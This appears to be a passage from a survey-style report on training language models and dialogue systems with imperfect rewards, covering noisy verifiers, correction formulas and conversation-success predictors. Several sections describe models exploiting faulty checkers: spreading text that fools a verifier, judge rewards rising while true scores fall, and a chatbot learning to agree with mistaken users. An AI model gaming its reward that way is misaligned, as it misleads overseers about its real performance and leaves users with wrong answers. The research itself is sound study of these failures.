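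In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three software tests. The model wrote 16 answers per problem, and each answer's score was the share of tests it passed. For each group of answers, they flipped all the test results with a set probability and otherwise left them unchanged.

On 90 held-out problems, the model scored 0.890 after training without errors. With flips in up to 20 per cent of groups, the average loss was under one percentage point, and at 30 per cent it was about two points. These losses are uncertain, with a confidence interval at the 20 per cent rate that runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Heavier noise clearly lowered the best score during training, which averaged 0.900 without errors, 0.817 with 40 per cent flips and 0.599 with 50 per cent.

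At a flip rate of 50 per cent, *J* is zero, but the model still finished above its untrained score of 0.487. This is probably because the reward also included a fixed penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. The flips did not affect this penalty, so the model could still learn to format its answers. As with the penalty for turns, the error-free part of the reward gained influence relative to the noisy part.

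*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is much less reassuring. It starts from a finding by Rulin Shao and colleagues that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems scored within 5 per cent of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

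They then rechecked the whole dataset with two OpenAI models, software that tests whether answers are equivalent, and manual checks of samples. This removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. A model trained on these did 8.5 to 10 per cent worse on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 per cent when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were.

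Mistakes in a real dataset did similar damage. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and trace much of the disagreement to the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues decided anew whether to flip the verdict each time a problem came up, so a wrong answer rewarded once would usually fail the next time. Zhu and Kang studied wrong answer keys, which reward the same wrong answer every time.

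Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys also came from the model's own mistakes. On a problem with such a key, correct answers never earn the reward, and a wrong answer that the model already tends to give always does. *J* is therefore negative for that problem, even if its average over the dataset is well above zero. They describe the result as a confirmation bias loop. The model earned 149 per cent more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, because its own mistakes were easy to repeat, and it soon explored fewer alternatives.

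The kind of error can't explain all the differences in results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also replaced correct answers with each model's most frequent wrong answer, but reported more encouraging results. Most models did about as well with up to 30 per cent of the answer keys wrong as with all of them correct. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even with 70 per cent wrong. Llama models got worse at those subjects, and a Qwen model got worse at graph problems, once half the keys were wrong.

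Part of the remaining conflict is about what counts as a good result. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that models still improve on their starting point, while Zhu and Kang emphasise how far they fall short of clean training. Both can be true of the same model. The first comparison matters more to a developer deciding whether to train at all, and the second to one deciding whether to pay for better labels.

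The contrast between Qwen and Llama suggests what a model learned beforehand matters a great deal. When Rahman and colleagues trained on just eight mathematics problems, a Llama model came close to its highest training reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302. The Qwen model improved far more on new problems. The Llama model often gave correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests it was memorising. It also learned wrong answer keys almost as easily as correct ones.

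The researchers then tested this explanation by training the Llama model further, first on about 52 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical material and then on worked solutions that showed the reasoning in full. After this preparation, the model improved even when 70 per cent of the keys were wrong. The same preparation without the written-out reasoning helped much less. This test is stronger evidence than the comparison between model families, which differ in many ways besides their knowledge of mathematics.

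These results may not hold for users' ratings. A model can learn enough mathematics beforehand to recognise good reasoning despite misleading rewards, but it can't learn in advance that a particular caller wants an address as well as a phone number.

A model's prior knowledge can also make faulty rewards look better than they are. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of one mathematical Qwen model by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test during its original training. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the tolerance to errors they found may be partly specific to Qwen.

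How errors are distributed within a group also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of groups as a whole, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883, almost the same as the 0.884 it reached without errors. It finished at 0.863 when they instead flipped the results of 10 per cent of individual answers, and at 0.852 when they flipped 10 per cent of individual test results. They ran each of the last two conditions only twice, but the larger losses are plausible. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so over many groups the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones and leave the average direction unchanged. Flipping single answers changes which answers look best within the group. Each user rates one interaction, so errors in users' ratings are more like single flips and probably do more harm than the whole-group result suggests.

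Finally, the training set-up can turn a delay into a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues with random errors, a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The set-up also lacked the usual limit on how far a single update can change the model, and restoring this limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, a KL penalty alone would make some of the loss permanent, so these results don't refute "rate, not fate", but they do show that it holds only under narrow conditions.

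### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A *systematic error* is a wrong reward tied to a feature of the response, such as its format or its closeness to the right answer. Random errors keep the same rates throughout training, but systematic errors can become much more or less common because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer, but also every wrong answer with a certain harmless feature. At first, 1 per cent of answers have the feature and the model gets 20 per cent of problems right. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent, so *J* is 0.99. But answers with the feature always pass, while those without it pass only 20 per cent of the time, so training makes the feature more common. Once every answer has it, every wrong answer passes, *J* is zero, and training no longer favours correct answers. A checker that accepts half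 of all wrong answers at random starts with a *J* of only 0.5, but its *J* never falls and the model keeps learning.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect learning in two small language models trained on arithmetic problems. With an exact checker, the models improved from about 20 to about 90 per cent correct. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives did too, even when the checker at first rejected nearly every correct answer, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections.

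Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, almost every answer passed and progress stalled. A second version of the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, so the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them towards errors in one direction.

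In other tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular piece of text. Gupta and Joshi give final scores for two of these tests, 64.3 per cent and 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for clean training. The models had adopted the style of answer in which the text usually appeared, rather than just inserting it into otherwise normal answers. In the first test, that style was compatible with correct arithmetic, so the models stopped improving but kept most of their gains. In the second, it led to wrong answers, and the models lost the skill they had started with.

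Egashira and colleagues found that the damage was largely predictable from how often a feature appeared before training and whether answers with it were better or worse than average. Common features that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare features that went with right answers spread along with them and caused a plateau. Rare features that went with wrong answers usually died out before the models could exploit them. So the initial rate of a rare systematic error doesn't reliably predict its harm on its own, and such an error isn't always worse than a frequent random one.

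Faulty checkers in ordinary use show the same range of results. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their software tests with a small language model as judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the final score was 0.869. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model never learned to exploit the gaps. Its training reward was inflated, but its real ability was unaffected.

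The callers' errors in 2011 were at least partly systematic, because callers missed far more failures under the trained policies, and purely random errors would have had the same rates under every policy. If callers approve calls in which the system behaves sensibly, then sensible behaviour earns reward even when the call fails. Sensible behaviour usually goes with real success, so the arithmetic experiments would suggest that performance plateaus rather than collapses. Once the system behaved sensibly, nearly everyone would approve, and the ratings would give it little reason to finish the task. A chatbot that learns to agree with its users could do worse, because agreeing with a mistaken user makes the answer wrong.

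## Correcting for errors in the ratings

The Cambridge engineers dealt with wrong ratings by discarding calls where the caller's report and the objective measure disagreed. A designer who knows how often users wrongly approve or reject can keep every call and adjust the rewards instead. The adjustment makes the rewards correct on average, though it doesn't identify which ratings are wrong. But the error rates are hard to find when only the users know their goals.

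### A reward that is right on average

When errors are random, failed calls have an average rating equal to the false-positive rate, and successful calls average *J* (Youden's index) more. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by *J* therefore brings the averages back to 0 and 1:

corrected rating = (rating − false-positive rate) / *J*

While the system was learning in the 2011 trial, callers approved 57 per cent of incomplete calls and rejected 6 per cent of complete ones, so *J* was 0.37. A "yes" counts as 1 and becomes 0.43/0.37, or about 1.16. A "no" counts as 0 and becomes −0.57/0.37, or about −1.54. The averages then come out as they should:

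- complete calls: 0.94 × 1.16 + 0.06 × (−1.54) ≈ 1
- incomplete calls: 0.57 × 1.16 + 0.43 × (−1.54) ≈ 0

However, the correction makes individual ratings less accurate. When a caller wrongly rejects a complete call, the corrected rating is off from the true value by 2.54 instead of 1. The variance from rating errors grows by a factor of 1/*J*², about 7.3 here.

The correction adds no information, because it subtracts the same number from every rating and divides by the same positive number. It can't change which of two policies has the better average or how many calls it takes to find out. It helps when the reward has other parts that the errors don't affect, such as the penalty for each turn. The correction restores the bonus for success from 7.4 points to 20, so taking eight extra turns to complete a task gains 12 points instead of losing 0.6. It also puts ratings from groups with different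 error rates on one scale.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, took this idea from work by Natarajan and colleagues on training classifiers with wrong labels. They proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. With two reward levels, their upper limit on the number of samples needed grows with 1/*J*². For more levels, such as satisfaction scores from 1 to 5, they use a *confusion matrix*, a table of the chances that each true level gets recorded as each other level. A five-point scale has 20 error rates to estimate instead of two. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards, including cases where the errors change which policy is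 best.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the error rates during training. For each combination of state and action, their program treated the most frequently observed reward as the true one and counted how often the others differed. Using these estimates raised average scores on five Atari video games by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. The gains varied by game, and at the 30 per cent error rate the score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

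The voting method needs the same situation to recur with the same true reward, which happens in video games but hardly ever in conversations. It also needs the correct reward to be the one given most often. Since callers approved 57 per cent of incomplete calls, a vote among them would usually record a failure as a success.

### Corrections in language-model training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The *backward correction* applies the formula above to each score, so it needs both error rates. The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It weights each answer's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with true scores.

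A simple choice of weights shows why one rate is enough. Each accepted answer gets a weight equal to the false-negative rate, and each rejected answer gets that rate minus one. With the callers' 6 per cent, the weights are 0.06 and −0.94. Successes then average 0.94 × 0.06 − 0.06 × 0.94 = 0, whatever the false-positive rate, and failures average −*J*. The gap between the two averages is still *J*, so these weights wouldn't restore the balance with a penalty for each turn. The weights equal the raw ratings minus 0.94, so if the error rates are the same everywhere, using them changes how much the updates vary but not their average direction.

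The forward correction has one advantage for user ratings. It uses the rate at which users reject complete calls, which was steadier than the false-positive rate among callers in 2011. They rejected 6 per cent of complete calls both during learning and with the simulator-trained policy, while their false-positive rate rose from 57 to 68 per cent.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate with an appeal system, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10 per cent. When the checker's wrong rejections depended on an answer's format, they report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

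In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) explain that the backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO because subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any fixed shift or rescaling. They therefore replaced the standard deviation of the observed scores with an estimate of the true scores' standard deviation, obtained by subtracting the variance due to errors. They also applied the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

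They tested the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (APPS), using existing reward models as checkers. These are the results with Dr. GRPO.

| Task and reward model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Model trained | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.61% | 74.88% |
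| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Programming, RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.55% | 8.68% |

Every model improved, but the smaller gains could be due to chance. With ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the correction without the adjusted standard deviation, which by their theory should change nothing. Accuracy fell from 76.47 to 72.82 per cent with one reward model and rose from 72.37 to 73.13 per cent with the other. A gain of two points is therefore weak evidence of improvement, since two runs that should have been equivalent differed by more than three points.

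In Dr. GRPO, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by *J*, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. A developer could get much the same effect without knowing any error rates, by reducing the penalty and taking larger training steps. The fairest test would compare the correction with training runs tuned this way.

The error rates in the table came from about 1,500 problems with known answers. The researchers made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers or, for the programming task, inserting bugs. A reward model may be better or worse at spotting these artificial mistakes than at spotting the ones a language model makes during training, so the estimated false-positive rates could be quite inaccurate.

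### What ratings alone can reveal

User ratings don't come with an answer key. Suppose a designer knows only that callers approved 76.9 per cent of calls, as they did during learning in 2011. All of these accounts fit:

| Calls that succeeded | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Calls approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.9% | 0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| 70% | 23% | 0% | 76.9% |
| 53.8% | 57% | 6% | 76.9% |

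A million more calls would give a more precise approval rate but would not show which row is right. The error rates are *not identifiable*, because different values predict exactly the same data. The Cambridge engineers could tell that the last row was right only from the recorded tasks.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a more general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). As Wang and colleagues summarise it, any learner can be misled if nothing is assumed about how its rewards are corrupted. For example, callers who want only a phone number and callers who also need an address but forget to ask could give identical ratings in every situation. A system trained on these ratings would learn the same policy for both groups, so it must serve at least one badly.

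Getting around the result requires another assumption or another source of information. Wang and colleagues assume that errors occur at random with fixed rates. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting a system learn the reward of a situation from several sources, so that reliable sources can be used to detect a corrupted one. They also suggest choosing at random among options whose observed reward is high enough, because the highest observed reward may be an error. Using several sources is hard to apply to a caller's goal because the caller is the only source. Choosing at random works best when corrupted rewards are rare, and wrong approvals were common in 2011.

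In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues study a system that receives feedback whose meaning it doesn't know at first, such as a gesture or a facial expression. They assume instead that the situation and the action affect the feedback only by affecting whether the action succeeds. Different actions then produce the same two kinds of feedback in different proportions, which lets the system learn to tell the two kinds apart. So that the system can work out which kind means success, they also assume that acting at random usually fails.

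That independence assumption is close to the definition of random error, so the 2011 callers probably violated it, because their errors were partly systematic. Richer feedback might still help, since a user's tone or next request could carry information that a key press doesn't. The method can work out from yes-or-no feedback alone which answer means success, but not how often users give the wrong one.

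If three people independently rate each call, their pattern of agreement can also be used to estimate both error rates and the share of successes, provided that the raters do better than chance and the rates are the same for every call. At the 2011 rates, a majority of three raters would approve 60 per cent of failures, more than the 57 per cent that one rater would approve. All three would approve 19 per cent of failures and 83 per cent of successes, so counting a call as a success only when the vote is unanimous would raise *J* from 0.37 to about 0.65.

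These figures hold only if the raters make mistakes independently. A caller who forgot the address will probably forget it each time they rate the call, and other listeners don't know the caller wanted it. Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

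### Errors that differ from one response to the next

Correcting ratings with a single pair of error rates can give the right averages overall but badly wrong values for particular kinds of failure. Suppose that callers approve 90 per cent of failures that are easy to miss, such as a forgotten postcode, and 7.5 per cent of obvious ones. If 60 per cent of failures are easy to miss, the overall false-positive rate is still 57 per cent. After the standard correction, obvious failures average −1.34 and easily missed ones 0.89, almost as high as real successes. The average over all failures is 0, but training does little to discourage the failures that callers miss.

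Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, try to solve this by estimating separate error rates for each response. Their method trains a reward estimator on ordinary yes-or-no ratings plus a small set of ratings known to be correct. It works in two stages:

1. A small neural network reads each prompt and response and predicts the chances of a wrong rejection and a wrong approval. The program uses these to correct the observed rating, with the same formula as before but different rates for each response. It then compares the corrected ratings with the trusted ones, using a measure called *optimal transport*, which is the least total change needed to turn one collection of data into another. The measure takes account of both the ratings and the similarity of the texts, so the network learns error rates that make corrected ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar responses.
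2. The estimator trains on all the noisy ratings with a correspondingly corrected *loss*, the number that measures how far its predictions are from the ratings. If the predicted error rates are right, the average loss equals what it would be with accurate ratings.

The researchers tested CleanRM on three public datasets, keeping 5 per cent of the training data as the trusted set and adding simulated errors to the rest. They measured performance by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

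| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best of 20 other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate error rates accounted for much of the gain. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error, though several other methods had smaller average absolute errors. Training a Qwen model with CleanRM instead of an uncorrected estimator raised its safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 on a standard set of attempts to obtain harmful answers.

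The simulated errors probably make the method look better than it is. Pan and colleagues generated them using the predictions of another reward model, so the errors followed a pattern that such a model can learn. Real users also make mistakes for reasons that don't appear in the text. The main comparison leaves out an estimator trained only on the trusted ratings, which would show how much the noisy ratings add.

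A more basic problem is deciding what counts as an error. Pan and colleagues illustrate noisy feedback with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They treat the practical reply as truly better, so they count a preference for sympathy as noise. But when a system serves individuals, a person who prefers sympathy may have reported their own goal accurately, and correcting the rating would then replace that goal with someone else's.

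### Repairing labels during training

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace suspect labels instead of adjusting rewards. They study mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. They call an error *inactive* if the model never produces the wrong answer in the key, and so can't earn reward for it, and *active* if the model sometimes produces that answer and learns to repeat it.

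Early in training, the model improved at about the same rate on problems with correct and incorrect answer keys. What it learned from the correct keys carried over, so it often found the right answer even where the key was wrong. *Online Label Refinement* uses this to correct the keys. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a problem's key with the model's most common answer, but only if that answer has been getting more frequent and has been the most common over the training so far.

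The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 per cent on six mathematics tests.

| Type of wrong key | Share of keys wrong | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| Inactive | 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| Active | 10% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Active | 50% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Active | 90% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

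When half the keys were wrong, more than 90 per cent of the replacement answers were correct. With 90 per cent active errors, the refined model barely improved on its starting point, presumably because too few correct keys remained for it to learn anything that generalised.

The method relies on right answers becoming more common as the model gets better at mathematics, which doesn't help identify what a particular caller wants. If a restaurant system usually gives only the phone number, and does so increasingly consistently, the two conditions would treat that habit as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe the danger of trusting a model's majority answer without an outside check. In one training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the rewards kept rising. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the original answer keys for problems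 that fail either condition.

### Keeping the corrections accurate

Error rates measured once can go out of date as the policy improves. Suppose the Cambridge engineers had measured them with the random policy, when callers approved 26 per cent of incomplete calls and rejected 20 per cent of complete ones. If they had used those rates to correct the simulator-trained policy's ratings, the corrected ratings would have averaged 0.78 for incomplete calls and 1.26 for complete ones. The gap of 0.48 would make a success worth 9.6 points instead of 20. Taking eight extra turns to complete a task would still gain 1.6 points, whereas with uncorrected ratings it would lose 2.8. An outdated correction can therefore be better than none, but a designer would have to keep measuring the rates to get the full benefit.

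At the error rates seen during learning, remeasuring *J* to within a fifth of its value with 95 per cent confidence would take about 210 calls known to have succeeded and 210 known to have failed. Failures become rarer as the policy improves, so the failed calls take longer to collect.

Updating the estimated error rates is not enough to correct systematic errors. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on answer keys that copied the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither the forward nor the backward correction has been tested on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

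Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. They add feedback from audits, which check whether some of the answers are really correct. This correction makes these errors less likely and correct answers more likely if it is strong enough to outweigh the checker's mistaken rewards. It worked in experiments with a language model even when they audited only some of the answers.

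How often to audit depends on the kind of error. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, some errors caused a permanent plateau in learning, but using a perfect checker on every tenth training step reduced this to a delay. Other errors caused learning to collapse. Preventing this required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the text that had fooled the faulty checker.

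An auditor of user ratings has to judge success without knowing the user's goal. An auditor who read the transcript of the Cote call would see two questions answered correctly and mark the call as a success, as did the caller who forgot the address. Such audits can make a user's mistaken ratings look accurate. The auditors of Alibaba's medical service, who found nearly all likes reasonable, didn't know the users' goals either. A designer who relied on audits like theirs would conclude that approvals needed almost no correction.

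If paid callers are assigned tasks, a designer can know which calls succeeded, measure how often the callers' ratings are wrong, and could apply those error rates to the public. But people who actually want a restaurant probably forget fewer of their own requirements, and they may rate more failed calls as successes out of politeness. The paid callers' error rates could therefore be too high or too low for the public, and the designer can't tell which from the public's ratings alone.

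## Predicting success from the record of a conversation

Corrected ratings still have to come from users, and most users of a public service never give a rating. A reward estimator could work without ratings if the record of a conversation showed clearly enough whether the user got what they wanted. The earliest well-known attempt to estimate this from the record used a formula with a few weights. Later attempts used neural networks trained on recorded or simulated calls, and developers now often give the whole record to a language model and ask it to judge whether the user succeeded.

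### A formula for satisfaction

In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed predicting a caller's satisfaction from how well the task went and how much trouble it took. Each test caller gets a task, which the evaluator writes down as a table of values called the key. For a train timetable phone line, the key might be a journey from Torino to Milano in the evening, on the 8 p.m. train. After the call, the evaluator fills in a blank copy of the table with what the caller and the system told each other, and compares it with the key.

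The *kappa coefficient* measures how well the tables match over a set of calls:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that agree with the key, and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if all values agree and 0 if agreement is no better than chance.

The other ingredients are *dialogue costs*, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The full formula is

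performance = α × N(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* × N(*cᵢ*)

where each *cᵢ* is a cost and α and the *wᵢ* are weights. N subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that quantities in different units can be added. To find the weights, callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression picks the values that bring the formula closest to their answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers and two timetable systems. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. It dropped the total number of utterances, partly because that correlated so closely with the number of repairs. The first system was more successful, with an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66, but it needed 27 repair utterances per call against about 10. The formula scored the second system higher, though with so few callers the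 difference was only a trend. Such a ranking may accurately reflect callers' feelings, but they fill in the survey before they experience the consequences of a wrong departure time, such as missing a train.

Once the weights in PARADISE are fixed, evaluators don't need to collect more surveys. But they still need a key to compute kappa for each new call, and they don't have one for calls from the public. They can replace kappa with the caller's report of whether the task was completed, but that means asking the user again.

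The formula has other weaknesses even where keys exist. In *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) note that regression assumes a roughly linear relationship between satisfaction and its predictors, and gives unstable weights when the predictors are strongly correlated. The satisfaction score is also questionable. It is usually the sum of answers to eight survey questions, from whether the system was easy to understand to whether the caller would use it regularly, and the total means little unless all eight questions measure the same thing.

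They also fitted the formula to two trials of a weather information line, with 76 and 68 users. A hidden human interpreted the users' speech in both trials and also chose the replies in the first, while a program chose them in the second. The two fitted formulas shared no predictors. The first relied mainly on how often the system had no data to offer, while the second used kappa, elapsed time and how often the system checked what had been said. With all observations included, the formulas explained 44 per cent of the variation in satisfaction in the first trial and 18 per cent in the second. Removing about a tenth of the observations as outliers raised these figures to 58 and 26 per cent.

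Some of this change is expected, because the second trial tested a different way of choosing replies. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because training keeps changing how the system chooses replies, so weights fitted to its early calls may not describe what callers care about later. Walker and colleagues advised caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of this kind with three systems, in which predictions were much better for a train timetable line than for a voice-dialling service.

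Success and costs can also leave out much of what people value in a conversation. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to calls between library users and librarians, and found that these measures alone predicted satisfaction poorly. One of the better predictors was how often the two people talked over each other while chatting about something other than the task, presumably a sign of rapport.

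### A network that follows the call

In 2015, Su and colleagues set out to predict success itself, with an estimator that never sees the caller's task. It works in three steps:

1. After each turn, the program records 617 numbers. Of these, 21 mark the type of the caller's latest utterance, such as a request for a detail, as the system understood it. Another 575 hold the system's *belief state*, its probabilities for what the caller wants and what has happened so far. The last 21 mark the system's own action and how much of the 30-turn limit has passed.
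2. A *recurrent neural network* reads the turns in order. It keeps a running summary of 300 numbers and updates the summary with the features of each turn, so it can handle calls of any length.
3. When the call ends, a final layer converts the summary into one prediction for the whole call.

The researchers chose features that a person would need to judge the call from a transcript. They also tried three kinds of prediction. The simplest predicts the probability of success, and the policy gets its 20 points if that probability is above one half. The other two predict the return, either as one of the possible whole numbers or as a continuous quantity. Since the return already includes the penalty for each turn, training with these two doesn't subtract it separately.

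The training data came from a simulated user talking to policies that were learning from scratch, so it contained both clumsy and competent behaviour. The simulated user's goal determined whether each call counted as a success or failure. One training set had 18,000 calls and the other had 1,000, with about equal numbers of successes and failures. An error generator corrupted the user's input in all the calls at a rate of 15 per cent.

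With the larger training set, every version labelled more than 93 per cent of test calls correctly. One test used 1,000 new calls at the same error rate, and another used 12,000 calls at error rates of 0, 15, 30 and 45 per cent. The recurrent network's estimates of the return were typically within about 3 points on the first test and 5 on the second. Performance was still reasonably good with only 1,000 training calls, where the plain success-or-failure version was the most accurate. A convolutional network, which scans the whole call for local patterns, usually did worse.

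The first test set had equal numbers of successes and failures, so 93 per cent accuracy corresponds to a Youden's index (*J*) of about 0.86. The callers in the 2011 trial scored 0.37 while the system was learning. But the network's task was easier, because its test used simulated callers much like those it had trained on.

### From simulated callers to real ones

The network might also work for real callers because simulated callers mention every requirement and ask for every detail in their task. For them, completing the task is the same as getting an answer to every request. The network's input includes the requests but not the task, so it should learn to check whether the system supplied what the caller asked for.

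That standard differs from the objective measure applied to a forgetful caller, so the network should predict success for the Cote call despite the missing address. The standard is close to the inferred-goal measure that Jurčíček and colleagues used, but it doesn't require transcribers.

Most of the 617 features come from the system's own guess about what the caller wants, so the success prediction could repeat the system's mistakes. Training on labels from the simulated user's real goal reduces this risk, because the network can learn signs that often accompany a mistake, such as a caller stating the same preference twice or probabilities that stay spread over several cuisines. A misunderstanding that leaves no such sign will still look like a success.

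Simulated failures also differ from real ones in length. In the calls Su and colleagues plotted for their 2018 work, most simulated failures lasted until the 30-turn limit. Real callers gave up whenever they lost patience, so their failed calls varied in length. A network trained on the simulator could easily learn to associate long calls with failure and short ones with success. It might then mistake a caller who hangs up in annoyance after four turns for one who found a restaurant quickly.

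### Training a live system with the predictor

Su and colleagues then used the network's predictions of success as the reward for a system that started with a random policy and learned from paid callers. The baseline used the group's usual filter, which keeps only calls where Obj and Subj agree. The team trained three policies with each method, using 500 calls per policy.

They then stopped training and had callers rate 100 calls with each policy.

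| | Filtered baseline | Neural predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls needed for 500 training examples | about 850 | 500 |
| Calls that callers reported as successes | 84.9% (± 2.2) | 89.5% (± 1.7) |
| Average quality rating, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 (± 0.09) | 3.94 (± 0.07) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. With these errors, a gap of 4.6 points could fairly easily be due to chance, and three policies per method is a small sample. Su and colleagues conclude only that the predictor trained a policy at least as good as the baseline's, which the data support. The saving in calls is more certain, because the network can score every call. The test also relies on callers' own reports, and callers tend to overlook incomplete answers. The researchers left out the objective measure because callers often strayed from their tasks.

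Their 2018 experiments included a harder comparison, with a policy trained directly on callers' reports of success, whether or not those reports were correct. Between the 400th and 500th training calls, callers reported success in 90.7 per cent of calls with that policy and 89.0 per cent with a policy trained using a predictor that had learned from 1,000 simulated calls. The difference wasn't statistically significant. At this stage, the predictor's main advantage was that it allowed training without asking callers whether their calls had succeeded.

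All of these callers were paid, because the Cambridge group had no public service to test. The experiments also covered only restaurants in one city. To make the predictor easier to apply to other subjects, the 2018 version replaced the 617 features with 74 that don't depend on the subject. They record, for example, how uncertain the system is about each preference but not which cuisines it is considering. The change reduced accuracy only slightly on the restaurant calls.

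The network can't detect a need that the caller never voiced, whatever features it uses, so it doesn't reward a policy for offering the address unasked. In principle, it could even train a policy to discourage questions, because each question a caller doesn't ask saves a turn, removes a chance for the policy to make a mistake, and leaves no unanswered request in the record.

### Rating how the conversation went

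Another approach estimates the quality of the conversation instead of whether it met its goal. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) uses a measure called *interaction quality*. At each exchange in a recorded call, three experts rate the quality of the conversation so far from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), and the median rating becomes the label. Experts give the ratings instead of callers because callers' own ratings vary so much.

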